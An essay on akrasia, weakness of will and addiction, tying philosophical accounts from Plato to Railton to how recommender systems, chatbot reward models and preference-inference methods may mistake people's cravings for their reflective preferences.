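# Addiction, akrasia and weak willpower in AI systems meant to serve people's long-term interests

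## Acting against one's own judgement, and what a machine sees of it

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best. For example, a person may smoke every day while wishing to quit. Philosophers have argued about akrasia since Plato, and economists study it as a problem of self-control. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn what people want from what they do. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next, learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. Chatbots learn in part from people's ratings of their replies. When someone acts against her own judgement, a system that learns from her behaviour may offer her more of what she is trying to give up.

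Suppose the smoker buys all her cigarettes from one shop, and the shop's software has recorded her purchases for five years. She buys a packet every weekday and two on Saturdays. The software can use that record to forecast next week's sales to her almost without error, but the record doesn't show that she wants to quit.

The wish to quit is common. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) estimates from a national survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7 per cent wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent had tried within the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded. Some people may have said they wanted to quit because it sounds respectable, but the share who tried is harder to explain that way. About a third of smokers did not want to quit, and their purchases over a month could be identical to hers.

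### What the smoker wants, in several senses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's influential 1970 definition of akrasia in three conditions. A person acts akratically in doing *b* if and only if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. A smoker meets these conditions when she lights a cigarette on purpose, believes she could leave it in the packet, and thinks that would be better overall.

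If any one of these conditions is missing, the case changes. If she lights up absent-mindedly, she has had a lapse of attention. If she believes she cannot stop herself, she is, as far as she can tell, under a compulsion. And if she thinks smoking is bad for her health but well worth it for the pleasure, she is not akratic, because she is doing what she judges best. A system supplied with medical facts could easily get this last case wrong and class every smoker as acting against her own judgement, including those who have weighed the matter and decided to carry on.

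Many authors use "akrasia" and "weakness of will" interchangeably, but the philosopher Richard Holton ties weakness of will to broken resolutions. *What in the world is weakness of will?* illustrates the difference with a smoker who sincerely admits that it isn't best for her to go on smoking, yet never plans to quit. She is akratic, but on Holton's account she isn't weak-willed, because she has no resolution to break.

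Economists start from a person's revealed preference, which is what she wants if we assume her choices show it. On that assumption, a smoker who buys a packet a day wants it more than the money. Her momentary preference is whatever she is most drawn to when she chooses, in this case a cigarette. Her reflective preference is what she endorses on calm and informed consideration, including about her own desires. She would rather not smoke, and perhaps would rather not crave cigarettes either. Revealed and momentary preferences usually coincide, but she may crave a cigarette when the shop is closed, or buy cigarettes through a standing order without craving one.

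Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. These are close to reflective preferences but not identical, because someone can reflect calmly and still misjudge her interests. Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has shown a preference that deserves respect. But they list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide: when people choose passively, when the options are complex, when the chooser has little experience, when someone is marketing to her, and when costs and benefits fall at different times.

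Passive choice can have a very large effect. At four companies discussed by Beshears and colleagues, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. An observer can't tell from either range how many employees wanted to save. For the smoker, the fifth circumstance matters most, because the pleasure is immediate and the illness comes decades later.

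### Why plans reverse

A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever comes now, and so reverses her plans when the time comes to act on them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with money. A present-biased person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

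Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. It multiplies the value of a reward delayed by *t* days by 1/(1+*kt*), where *k* sets how steeply value falls. With *k* = 1, a reward tomorrow counts for half as much as the same reward today. The usual alternative, exponential discounting, multiplies the value by δ^*t*, where δ is a fixed number no greater than 1. The table shows both, with δ = 0.9.

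| Weights | Earlier payment due | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 | today | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 | in 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | today | 100 | 99 | $100 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | in 30 days | 4.24 | 4.20 | $100 |

Under the hyperbolic weights, the person prefers the later payment when 110/(1+*k*(*t*+1)) is greater than 100/(1+*kt*), which simplifies to *t* > 10 − 1/*k*. With *k* = 1, she prefers to wait while the first payment is more than nine days away, and switches once it is closer than that. With *k* = 0.2, which discounts delay less steeply, she switches at five days. Under exponential weights, she compares 100δ^*t* with 110δ^(*t*+1). Dividing both by δ^*t* leaves 100 and 110δ, neither of which depends on *t*, so she prefers the same payment every day.

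Impatience alone therefore does not make someone abandon a plan. An exponential discounter who cares very little about the future may smoke all her life without ever resolving to stop.

Economists often use a simpler form of present bias, which multiplies everything after the present moment by one extra factor β (with β = 1 the weights are exponential again). Beshears and colleagues apply it to an investment that costs 4 and brings 6 one period later, and the same arithmetic fits quitting smoking. Suppose β is one half and there is no other discounting. In advance, the effort and the benefit are both halved, so quitting is worth −2 + 3 = 1. On the day itself the effort counts in full, so quitting is worth −4 + 3 = −1. On Friday, the smoker therefore chooses to quit on Monday, but when Monday comes she chooses to smoke. She has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and Beshears and colleagues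 conclude that choices alone cannot show which set represents her interests, so some further assumption about value is needed.

A preference reversal of this kind is akrasia in Davidson's sense only if the smoker still judges on Monday that quitting would be better. The formula doesn't specify whether she does, or whether her judgement has temporarily changed along with her choice.

Present-biased people also differ in how well they foresee their own reversals. A naive agent assumes on Friday that she will weigh things the same way on Monday, so she buys a last carton without worrying. A sophisticated agent foresees that the pull will be stronger at the time. In an example from Evans and colleagues, she takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. But foreseeing the pull doesn't weaken it, so if every route passes the doughnuts, she may well give in, and know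 beforehand that she will.

A sophisticated agent therefore has a reason to want a commitment device, which is a restriction a person places in advance on her own later choices. The smoker might give her bank card to a friend for the weekend. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a version for phones. Participants in the experiment could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the following day. Once a participant had used up the time, the software blocked the app. Because of the delay, participants chose each limit before they faced the next day's temptation.

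If a user asks for such a limit, that is good evidence that she expects to act against her present wishes. Declining one is much weaker evidence about whether she will, because contented users don't need a limit and naive users wrongly think they don't.

### Two meanings of addiction

Economists define addiction by two components, and Allcott and colleagues use nicotine to explain both. One is habit formation, in which using more now raises later use and cutting down now lowers it. Formal models often represent this with a habit stock, a running total of past consumption that fades with time and increases the desire to consume now. The other is a self-control problem, in which a person intends to use less in future and fails to follow through. The two reinforce each other, because a lapse tonight adds to the habit stock, which makes a lapse tomorrow more likely.

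Habit formation without a self-control problem need not harm anyone. It can reflect learning, as when a person enjoys the piano more the longer she has played.

The DSM-5, the main American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction in its chapter on substance-related and addictive disorders. The signs are difficulty controlling one's gambling and continuing despite harmful consequences. The manual has no entry for social media addiction, and researchers still dispute how to define it.

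Allcott and colleagues point out that the clinical signs correspond closely to the economic components. But the economic definition also covers many people whom no clinician would diagnose, because habit and self-control problems come in degrees and researchers can measure them in anyone. Attributing part of someone's phone use to "digital addiction" in this sense means that she uses the phone more than she would with full self-control, whether or not she is ill.

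### How recommenders and chatbots learn

The social network X has published code for its main feed. X (2026), in the notes that accompany the code, describes how the software collects candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A neural network takes in the user's past engagement, meaning measured use such as likes, replies and clicks. For each candidate post it then estimates the probability of fifteen different actions. Among them are liking the post, replying, clicking, watching the video and dwelling on it, as well as muting or blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals:

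Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. X included the other weights, such as how much a reply counts compared with a pause to read, in a later release of code, according to the technology site Slashdot.

Systems of this kind record what the user did after each post, and training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit such outcomes more closely. All fifteen actions are things a user does while looking at the feed. She can mark a post as uninteresting, but no action records that she wished the next morning she had gone to bed. If the shop ranked its offers this way, it would put cigarettes at the top of the smoker's screen, most reliably at the hour when she usually gives in, and a more accurate model would only time the offer better.

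Feeds ranked by engagement drift from what users say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared each user's algorithmic feed with a feed of the accounts they had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that agreed with them. The finding concerns outrage more than self-control. Acting on outrage isn't always a failure of self-control, since a person who answers an infuriating post may still think, on reflection, that it deserved an answer.

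Chatbots learn from a different signal. A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, then asks people to compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a second model, called a reward model, which scores replies. In a common version, if two replies have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first as 1/(1+e^−(*r*₁−*r*₂)). The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its replies tend to score highly. Developers also use written principles and automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs.

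Suppose the smoker, after a miserable day, asks a chatbot whether one cigarette would really matter. One reply assures her that it wouldn't, and another reminds her of the date she had set for quitting. If she rates the replies right away, her rating measures which one she liked reading at that moment. If a hired rater judges them, the rater never learns whether she smoked. Raters may well favour the second reply, though experiments would have to test that. But a rating of a single reply contains no information about how she will regard the conversation a week later.

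### Good prediction, wrong conclusion

A system can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the person values. A smoker who regrets smoking and one who is content may buy the same packets on the same days. The same forecast fits both, so neither better forecasts of their purchases nor a longer record of them will tell the two apart. Methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer an agent's goals from its behaviour given an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, usually assume that people choose what they themselves consider best, apart from random slips. Evans and colleagues object that human errors are more systematic, and give the example of a daily smoker who regrets smoking. Random slips cancel out over many choices, but her lapses all go the same way, so after five years of them such a method would infer with high confidence that she prefers smoking.

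A wider record might help, since a person who wants to quit smoking may buy nicotine patches. But most leave no such trace. VanFrank and colleagues found that only 38.3 per cent of those who had tried to quit used counselling or medication. The software could also ask the smoker what she wants. It would then have her stated judgement, made calmly if it chose the right moment, but it would still have to decide what to do when she ordered cigarettes at eight that evening. The questions are therefore how a system could learn what a person wants on reflection, and when it may act on what it learns.

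Philosophical argument can help to settle whether the smoker still holds her judgement when she lights up, and whether it deserves more weight than her craving, but it cannot establish how many people are like her. Mathematical models of temptation and addiction show what follows if she discounts the future in a particular way, including when a more tempting feed leaves its users worse off. Attempts to infer preferences from choices can establish how much of her reflective preference is recoverable, and under which assumptions. To learn what changes when a temptation weakens, researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to time limits, payments or different chatbots. Usage records from video platforms and chatbots cover far more people over far longer periods but, like the shop's ledger, they record only what people did. Company rules and laws establish what firms have promised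 or must do, but only the other evidence can show whether users then end up any closer to what they wanted.

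## Philosophical accounts of how weakness of will is possible

Most people think they sometimes do one thing while believing that another would be better. Philosophers have found this hard to explain, because a person's free and deliberate actions usually reflect her view of what is best. If a smoker lights a cigarette while saying it would be better not to, a listener may suspect that the smoker doesn't mean it or can't help it. Some philosophers have argued that at least one of these must be true in every such case.

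### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated in 1924), Socrates attacks the common explanation of weakness of will. Most people, he says, think a man can know what is best, be able to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes him. They regard knowledge as a slave that any stronger force can drag about.

Socrates argues that it is absurd to explain weakness of will by saying that a man does evil knowingly because pleasure overcomes him. He starts from a view he expects most people to accept, that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. They call overindulgence bad only because it later brings disease and poverty, and surgery good only because it later brings health. If that view is right, "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, so the explanation becomes "he does evil knowingly, because good overcomes him". Everyone agrees that the man made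 a mistake, so the good he gained must be smaller than the evil he brought on himself. The explanation therefore means that he knowingly accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and Socrates thinks nobody would do that.

Plato has Socrates explain that a man "overcome by pleasure" has misjudged its size, because pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near. Socrates concludes that being overcome in this way is really ignorance, and that people need an art of measurement to correct for distance. On this account, a smoker lights up because the cigarette in her hand looks better than it is and an illness decades away looks milder than it is. At that moment she thinks smoking is the better choice.

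The argument depends on its first premise, which Socrates invites his opponents to withdraw. Someone who values keeping her word for its own sake can't swap "good" for "pleasure" as his argument requires. He also assumes that people always pursue what they take to be the greater good, which is close to what he set out to prove.

Aristotle replies in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can "know" something in two senses, because they can have knowledge with or without using it. It would be extraordinary for someone to act against knowledge they are using, but not against knowledge they merely have. His example is a man who believes that he should not taste sweet things, and also believes that everything sweet is pleasant. He sees that the food in front of him is sweet. Because he has an appetite for sweet things, he connects what he sees with the belief about pleasure, and he eats.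 He still believes that he should not taste sweet things, but he doesn't apply that belief to this piece of food.

Aristotle compares the weak-willed person to someone asleep, mad or drunk, since strong desire alters the body as those conditions do. The person may still say the right words, but that doesn't show understanding, since a drunk can recite verses of Empedocles and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject they don't yet understand. If a smoker says "I really shouldn't" while lighting a cigarette, Aristotle would compare her to an actor speaking lines.

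Aristotle's account concedes a good deal to Socrates. The smoker still knows that smoking is bad for her, and desire does not defeat that general knowledge, but she lacks an active grasp that it applies to this cigarette. Unlike Socrates, Aristotle can distinguish her from the contented smoker. The self-indulgent person thinks he should always pursue the present pleasure, whereas the akratic person doesn't think so and pursues it anyway. Aristotle also separates people who deliberate and then fail to abide by the result from excitable people who don't deliberate at all. He likens the akratic person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them.

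### Davidson's three claims

In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare revived Socrates' denial of weakness of will in a new form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Hare held that judging "I ought to do *a*" commits a person to the command "let me do *a*", and that nobody sincerely accepts a command to herself without obeying it when she can. If the smoker could have left the cigarette in the packet and didn't, then on Hare's view she never fully judged that she ought to leave it there. She may have meant only that other people would say she ought to. This view goes further than treating choices as evidence of what people value, because it makes the link between choice and judgement true by definition.

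A few years later, J. L. Austin described a case that doesn't fit this account well. An ice-cream dessert is cut into one portion for each person at dinner, and one guest takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the food or lose control of himself. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Donald Davidson wanted to keep a close connection between judgement and action without denying that such things happen. His 1970 paper presents the puzzle as a conflict between three claims, each of which he found plausible:

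1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If a person judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. People sometimes act akratically: they intentionally do *b* while believing that they could do *a* and judging that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

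If a smoker judges it better to leave the cigarette in the packet than to smoke it, then by the second claim she wants to leave it there more than she wants to smoke it. By the first claim, if she intentionally does either, she leaves it there. So she can't intentionally smoke it, yet the third claim implies that people like her do.

Davidson's solution treats "all things considered" judgements as conditional. When people deliberate, they make judgements of the form "in light of *r*, *a* is better than *b*". A smoker may judge that leaving the cigarette is better in light of her health, and that smoking it is better in light of her miserable day. These judgements don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a different consideration. A judgement made in light of everything she thinks relevant is still conditional, so it differs from the unconditional judgement that *a* is simply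 better. Similarly, a detective may think that all the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it.

The second claim concerns unconditional judgements and the third concerns conditional ones, so all three can be true. The smoker judges that everything she has considered favours leaving the cigarette, but she never goes on to conclude that leaving it is better. According to the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, Davidson holds that she instead concludes that smoking is better. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a cake to explain how she could do so. The eater bases her unconditional judgement on the cake's deliciousness alone, leaving aside its effect on health, which she considers more important.

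Davidson thinks the smoker is irrational, though she doesn't contradict herself. She breaks what he calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons available to them. The pleasure gives her a reason to smoke but, as she sees it, she has no reason to smoke rather than refrain.

### Clear-eyed akrasia

Many philosophers think Davidson's solution leaves out the most important cases. Michael Bratman described a depressed man, Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early and needs a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike the detective, Sam has already reached a verdict, and he is acting against it.

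Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia. The notes to Julia Haas's *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) list other names for it, including "last-ditch" and "strict" akrasia. Davidson's first two claims rule out clear-eyed akrasia, so he would have to say that Sam is wrong about his own opinion.

*Acting against your better judgement* (2021) defends a view like Davidson's by arguing that a weak-willed person makes two conflicting judgements, one from the perspective she is actually in and one from the perspective she thinks she ought to be in. Sam can therefore be sincere about abstaining even though drinking still seems good to him from his actual perspective.

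Alfred Mele instead gives up the second claim. He argues that how strongly a person desires something may not match how highly she values it, for example because the reward is close. Socrates may then have been right that nearness matters but wrong that it changes her judgment of the reward's worth. Just as a mountain can look small to a traveller who knows it is high, a cigarette may attract a smoker more as it gets closer without seeming any more worthwhile to her.

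Critics worry that a person driven by a desire so far out of line with her judgement is not acting freely. The philosopher Neil Levy gives an example that suggests a partial answer in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an online roundtable on the Brains Blog. Nessa watches Netflix when she thinks she ought to be writing a paper. She would have written if someone had paid her to, or if there had been less to watch. Someone who responds to incentives like this has some control over what she does, even when she uses it badly.

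Sam is invented, so his case can't show that clear-eyed akrasia ever occurs, and Aristotle could compare Sam's reply to an actor's lines. But the description contains no contradiction, and it sounds familiar. Anyone who insists that every such person is confused or insincere needs evidence independent of their own theory.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton ties weakness of will to broken resolutions and thinks this debate has focused on the wrong failure. On his account, a smoker who thinks she should stop but has never resolved to is akratic but not weak-willed.

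In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. Weakness of will, on his account, is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those desires. It can be reasonable to break a resolution. For example, a person who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, shows no weakness if she drinks after one day.

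Weakness of will can also occur without akrasia. Suppose the smoker resolves on Friday to quit on Monday. On Monday she wants a cigarette, persuades herself that a stressful week is a bad time to quit, and smokes. She has abandoned her resolution because of the desire it was meant to overcome, yet she is doing what she now thinks best. Alison McIntyre argues that this is usually worse than smoking while admitting that one shouldn't, because the person who admits it is at least clear-headed about her reasons.

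Holton originally claimed that his definition captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will", but he withdrew the claim after running surveys with Joshua May. Their paper, *What in the world is weakness of will?*, concludes that people apply the term more readily when a case includes a broken resolution or akrasia, but that neither is enough alone. Lubomira Radoilska argues in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* that akrasia remains the more basic of the two failures.

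Holton also explains why a smoker who already wants to quit might need a resolution. She wants to quit soon and also wants the next cigarette. She can have both, since one more cigarette doesn't prevent her from quitting soon, and the same will be true tomorrow. Once she resolves to quit on a particular date, smoking on that date counts as a failure.

Holton argues that a smoker who has resolved to quit must avoid reconsidering her resolution if she is to keep it. She may remind herself of it, but if she reopens the question while she wants a cigarette, her desire may distort her answer. Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies were far less successful at waiting, whether they saw the single cookie or the pair. Many of the children who succeeded distracted themselves, for example by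 singing or covering their eyes. Other research he cites found that thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, unless those benefits are much larger than the temptation. Showing the smoker a list of the advantages of quitting just as she wants a cigarette might therefore make her more likely to smoke.

Holton also proposed that willpower tires with use, like a muscle. This part of his theory has held up less well than the rest. Levy, who once defended a similar view, says in the roundtable that he lost confidence in it after crucial experiments failed to replicate.

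### When the judgement itself changes

In the roundtable, Levy proposes that some people who appear to act against their judgement have changed it. He takes the term "judgement shift" from Holton and explains the shift through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, dopamine activity rose when a reward was unexpected. Once an animal had learned that a signal predicted the reward, it rose at the signal instead of at the reward.

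Addictive drugs interfere with the way the brain learns to predict rewards because they raise dopamine directly. The drug still produces a surge, as if it were better than expected, however well the brain predicts it. The brain responds by strengthening its reaction to the cues that precede the drug, but this never makes the surge go away. So a packet of cigarettes on the table comes to produce a powerful signal that something unexpectedly good is available. That signal conflicts with the smoker's picture of a world in which she doesn't smoke, and one way to remove the conflict is to revise the picture. She now thinks smoking is all right, or all right today because the day has been so hard. Levy suggests that a weaker version of this process may explain ordinary temptation, though he calls this speculative.

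But some addicts say they disapprove of what they are doing even as they do it. The psychologist Nick Heather, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that addicts consistently act against both their earlier resolutions and their present judgements. If he is right about even some of them, judgement shift can't explain every case of addiction. Holton also disagrees with Levy in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He thinks ordinary temptation typically shifts a person's judgement, whereas addiction disconnects what she desires from what she judges best.

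Levy replies that disapproval before or after smoking is compatible with his account, since the smoker may have changed her mind in between. The survey in which two thirds of American smokers said they wanted to quit doesn't count against him, because it didn't cover what they thought while smoking. He also doubts that people know their own judgements well. Someone who says "I shouldn't be doing this" may be reporting what her health requires and mistaking that for her overall judgement.

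If this last reply lets Levy set aside every report of disapproval, nothing an addict says could count against his account. Behaviour would still provide a little evidence. A smoker who lights one cigarette and hands the rest of the packet to a friend probably doesn't think smoking is best, though she may have decided that one is acceptable. Judgement shift is most plausible as an explanation of only some lapses, and Levy himself doubts that any single mechanism explains them all.

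Edmund Henden questions whether addiction is a form of weak will. Many addicts try very hard to abstain, with effort that would normally be enough to succeed, and some keep taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. Their continued use undermines any account on which addicts simply overvalue the drug's pleasure. It doesn't refute Levy's account, because the mechanism he describes depends on how strongly the brain reacts to a signal.

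### Habits and competing goals

Other contributors to the roundtable trace the gap between judgement and action to how the brain makes decisions. Haas describes three decision systems. A hardwired system approaches attractive things and avoids unpleasant ones, a habitual system repeats what has worked well before, and a deliberative system works through the consequences of each option. Control goes to whichever system is likely to be most accurate in the situation, even if another system rates a different action more highly.

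The habitual system usually takes control in familiar situations. Haas applies this to Davidson's example of a man in bed who remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. The man judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but gets up to brush them anyway. Haas explains the case of Austin's dinner guest differently, saying that the dessert is so attractive that the hardwired system cuts short his deliberation about the alternative.

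Some of the evidence for a separate habitual system comes from rats. Haas's paper describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for a reward, which the researchers then paired with something noxious. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but those with long training kept pressing it.

Agnes Moors, also in the Brains Blog roundtable, doubts that this carries over to people, and points to five failed attempts to produce such habits in humans. She rejects the usual dual-process explanation, in which an automatic habit makes the smoker reach for a cigarette and slower reasoning is too weak to stop it. In her view, two goals compete, and both can operate automatically. The smoker wants to be healthy, but she may also want relief from severe stress, and one cigarette is more likely to bring relief tonight than one evening's abstinence is to prevent cancer. The smoker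 may not realise how stressed she is. Some behaviour that looks weak-willed would then be an effective way of pursuing a goal that nobody, including the person, has noticed.

Chandra Sripada defends the idea of a separate faculty of will. He suggests that the brain unconsciously estimates whether self-control is worth the effort, and that this estimate can differ from conscious judgement. Zina Ward is sceptical of theories that divide the mind into systems. She argues that a driver who means to go to a party but absent-mindedly heads for work is controlled by habit without being weak-willed, so Haas's description is too broad. She adds that such theories imply that the remedy is more deliberation, when less may work better, as when someone who wants to eat vegetarian food reads only the vegetarian part of the menu.

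### The same cigarette, different help

These accounts offer anyone modelling a person different explanations of the same act. When the smoker buys a packet at eight in the evening, her judgement may have shifted, she may be acting against a judgement she still holds, or she may have given up a resolution, which can accompany either of the others. A system that infers her judgement from the purchase in effect adopts Hare's view. Models in which her preferences reverse as the cigarette gets closer can represent a shift in judgement, but Nora Heinzelmann points out in the roundtable that they have difficulty representing someone who orders dessert while sincerely saying that she would do better without it. Those models treat choosing something and preferring it as the same by definition.

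If her judgement shifts when she sees cigarettes, asking her at eight what she wants will only elicit the shifted judgement. Keeping the cigarettes out of sight beforehand would help more. Levy notes that supermarkets do the reverse when they put chocolate bars beside the tills. If she still thinks she shouldn't smoke, she will say so at eight, and more facts about lung disease are unlikely to help her. She needs something that makes the cigarette harder to get, such as a friend who keeps the packet. If she is about to give up a resolution, a brief reminder of the date may be enough, while an invitation to weigh the pros and cons again could lead her to abandon it. And if Moors is right about her stress, all of these could fail until she finds another way to relieve it.

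Philosophers can show that clear-eyed akrasia involves no contradiction, but argument alone can't determine how many people are like Sam, how often each of these mechanisms occurs, or which one is at work on a given evening. Levy doubts that people can tell by introspection which it is. Researchers could ask people what they judge best before, during and after a craving, and could randomly vary the help they receive. Even then, knowing that a smoker disapproves of her own smoking would not establish that her disapproval should outweigh her desire.

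## Arguments over which of a person's preferences should count

When someone's judgement conflicts with her desire, anyone who wants to help her has to decide which to serve. Siding with the judgement needs a defence, even if it seems natural, because the desire is hers too and she may feel it more strongly.

Suppose a woman who drinks more than she would like asks her local bartender at noon, while sober, not to serve her that night, whatever she says later. At ten she comes in and asks for a whisky. The bartender can grant only one of her two requests. An app designer faces a similar choice when a user sets a limit at noon and tries to lift it at night.

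### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argued that some desires belong to a person more fully than others. In his terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition.

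Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, which would require wanting the craving to lead to action.

Frankfurt compares three people who have the same physical addiction and give in every time. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade.

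The unwilling addict has a second-order volition, meaning that he wants his desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks the addict identifies himself with that desire by forming this volition, and can therefore sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. This gives a helper a reason to favor the desire to refrain, since handing him the drug would assist a desire he has disowned. A willing addict has adopted the desire for the drug, so the same reasoning favors that desire instead. The wanton addict identifies with neither desire, so Frankfurt's claim gives a helper no reason to favor either.

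At noon, the drinker wants her desire to stay sober to prevail. If she asks for whisky at ten while wishing she didn't want it, she resembles the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt's view gives the bartender a reason to refuse. But by ten she may be glad to want a drink. In that case, Frankfurt's distinction supports her request to stay sober at noon and her request for whisky at ten.

Frankfurt was explaining free will and personhood, and he didn't offer a rule for helpers. He also allowed that people can form second-order volitions without serious thought. If the drinker swears off whisky for the night to impress someone she has just met, she has a second-order volition, but it doesn't obviously deserve more weight than her desire to drink.

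### Watson's appeal to values

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire should gain any authority from being about another desire. A drinker may want whisky and also want not to act on that desire. This second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it just adds another desire to the conflict. She could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, just as a wanton addict does not care which of his cravings he acts on. A third-order desire would raise the same question.

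Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He replied that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can insist that there is no further question of whether he wants to want that. Watson rejected this reply. If "decisively" only means that the person refuses to consider any higher desires, he has stopped at an arbitrary point. If it means more than that, his commitment gives the desire its authority, and ranking desires into orders does not help explain that authority.

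Watson thinks Frankfurt also misdescribes how people decide. In Watson's view, they usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on, and their answer expresses what they value. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She wants to act on the corresponding desire because she values its object.

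A person can desire something without valuing it. In one of Watson's examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees nothing good in doing so. More often, a person values what she desires, but less than the strength of her desire suggests. Watson allows that people can also value satisfying an appetite. Most people value eating partly because they enjoy satisfying their hunger, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. A drinker may value whisky in the same way, so a bartender can't infer from her craving that she doesn't value it.

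He might learn more by comparing what she thinks of an evening whisky when she wants one with what she thinks when she doesn't. Watson, like Levy, allows that a desire can shift a person's judgement while it lasts, and adds that alcohol can do the same. Someone who thinks eating when hungry is worthwhile still thinks so after dinner. If the drinker approves of whisky at ten only because she craves it then, her approval is poor evidence of what she values, and her request at noon is better evidence.

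But Watson admits that it is hard to tell valuing from desiring by looking at behaviour, because valuing something partly means being disposed to pursue it. He also calls it something of a fiction that most people have a coherent plan of life. The drinker may have no settled values on some matters.

### What a fully informed self would want

A calm person can still be mistaken. A drinker may believe that an occasional whisky will ruin her liver when it won't, or not know that her new medicine makes even one drink dangerous. Ideal-advisor accounts correct for such errors by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want for her.

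*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea that informed preferences are the ones that count to John Stuart Mill, who compared pleasures by asking people who knew both. It lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the idea's later defenders. Sobel illustrates its appeal with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other unhappy. Marrying him wouldn't benefit her. Someone who doesn't want pineapple because he has never tasted it, on the other hand, might still benefit from eating some.

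Sidgwick held that a person's good on the whole is roughly what they would desire if they could foresee and vividly imagine the consequences of every course open to them. Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But a craving might survive this exposure, since a drinker could go over everything doctors know about alcohol and still want whisky.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, together with faultless reasoning about means and ends. What this idealized person, A+, wants for himself may differ from what is good for A. For example, A+ has no use for more information, though A may need it badly. To avoid this difficulty, Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's situation.

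Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, rather than the recommendation, make clear fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them.

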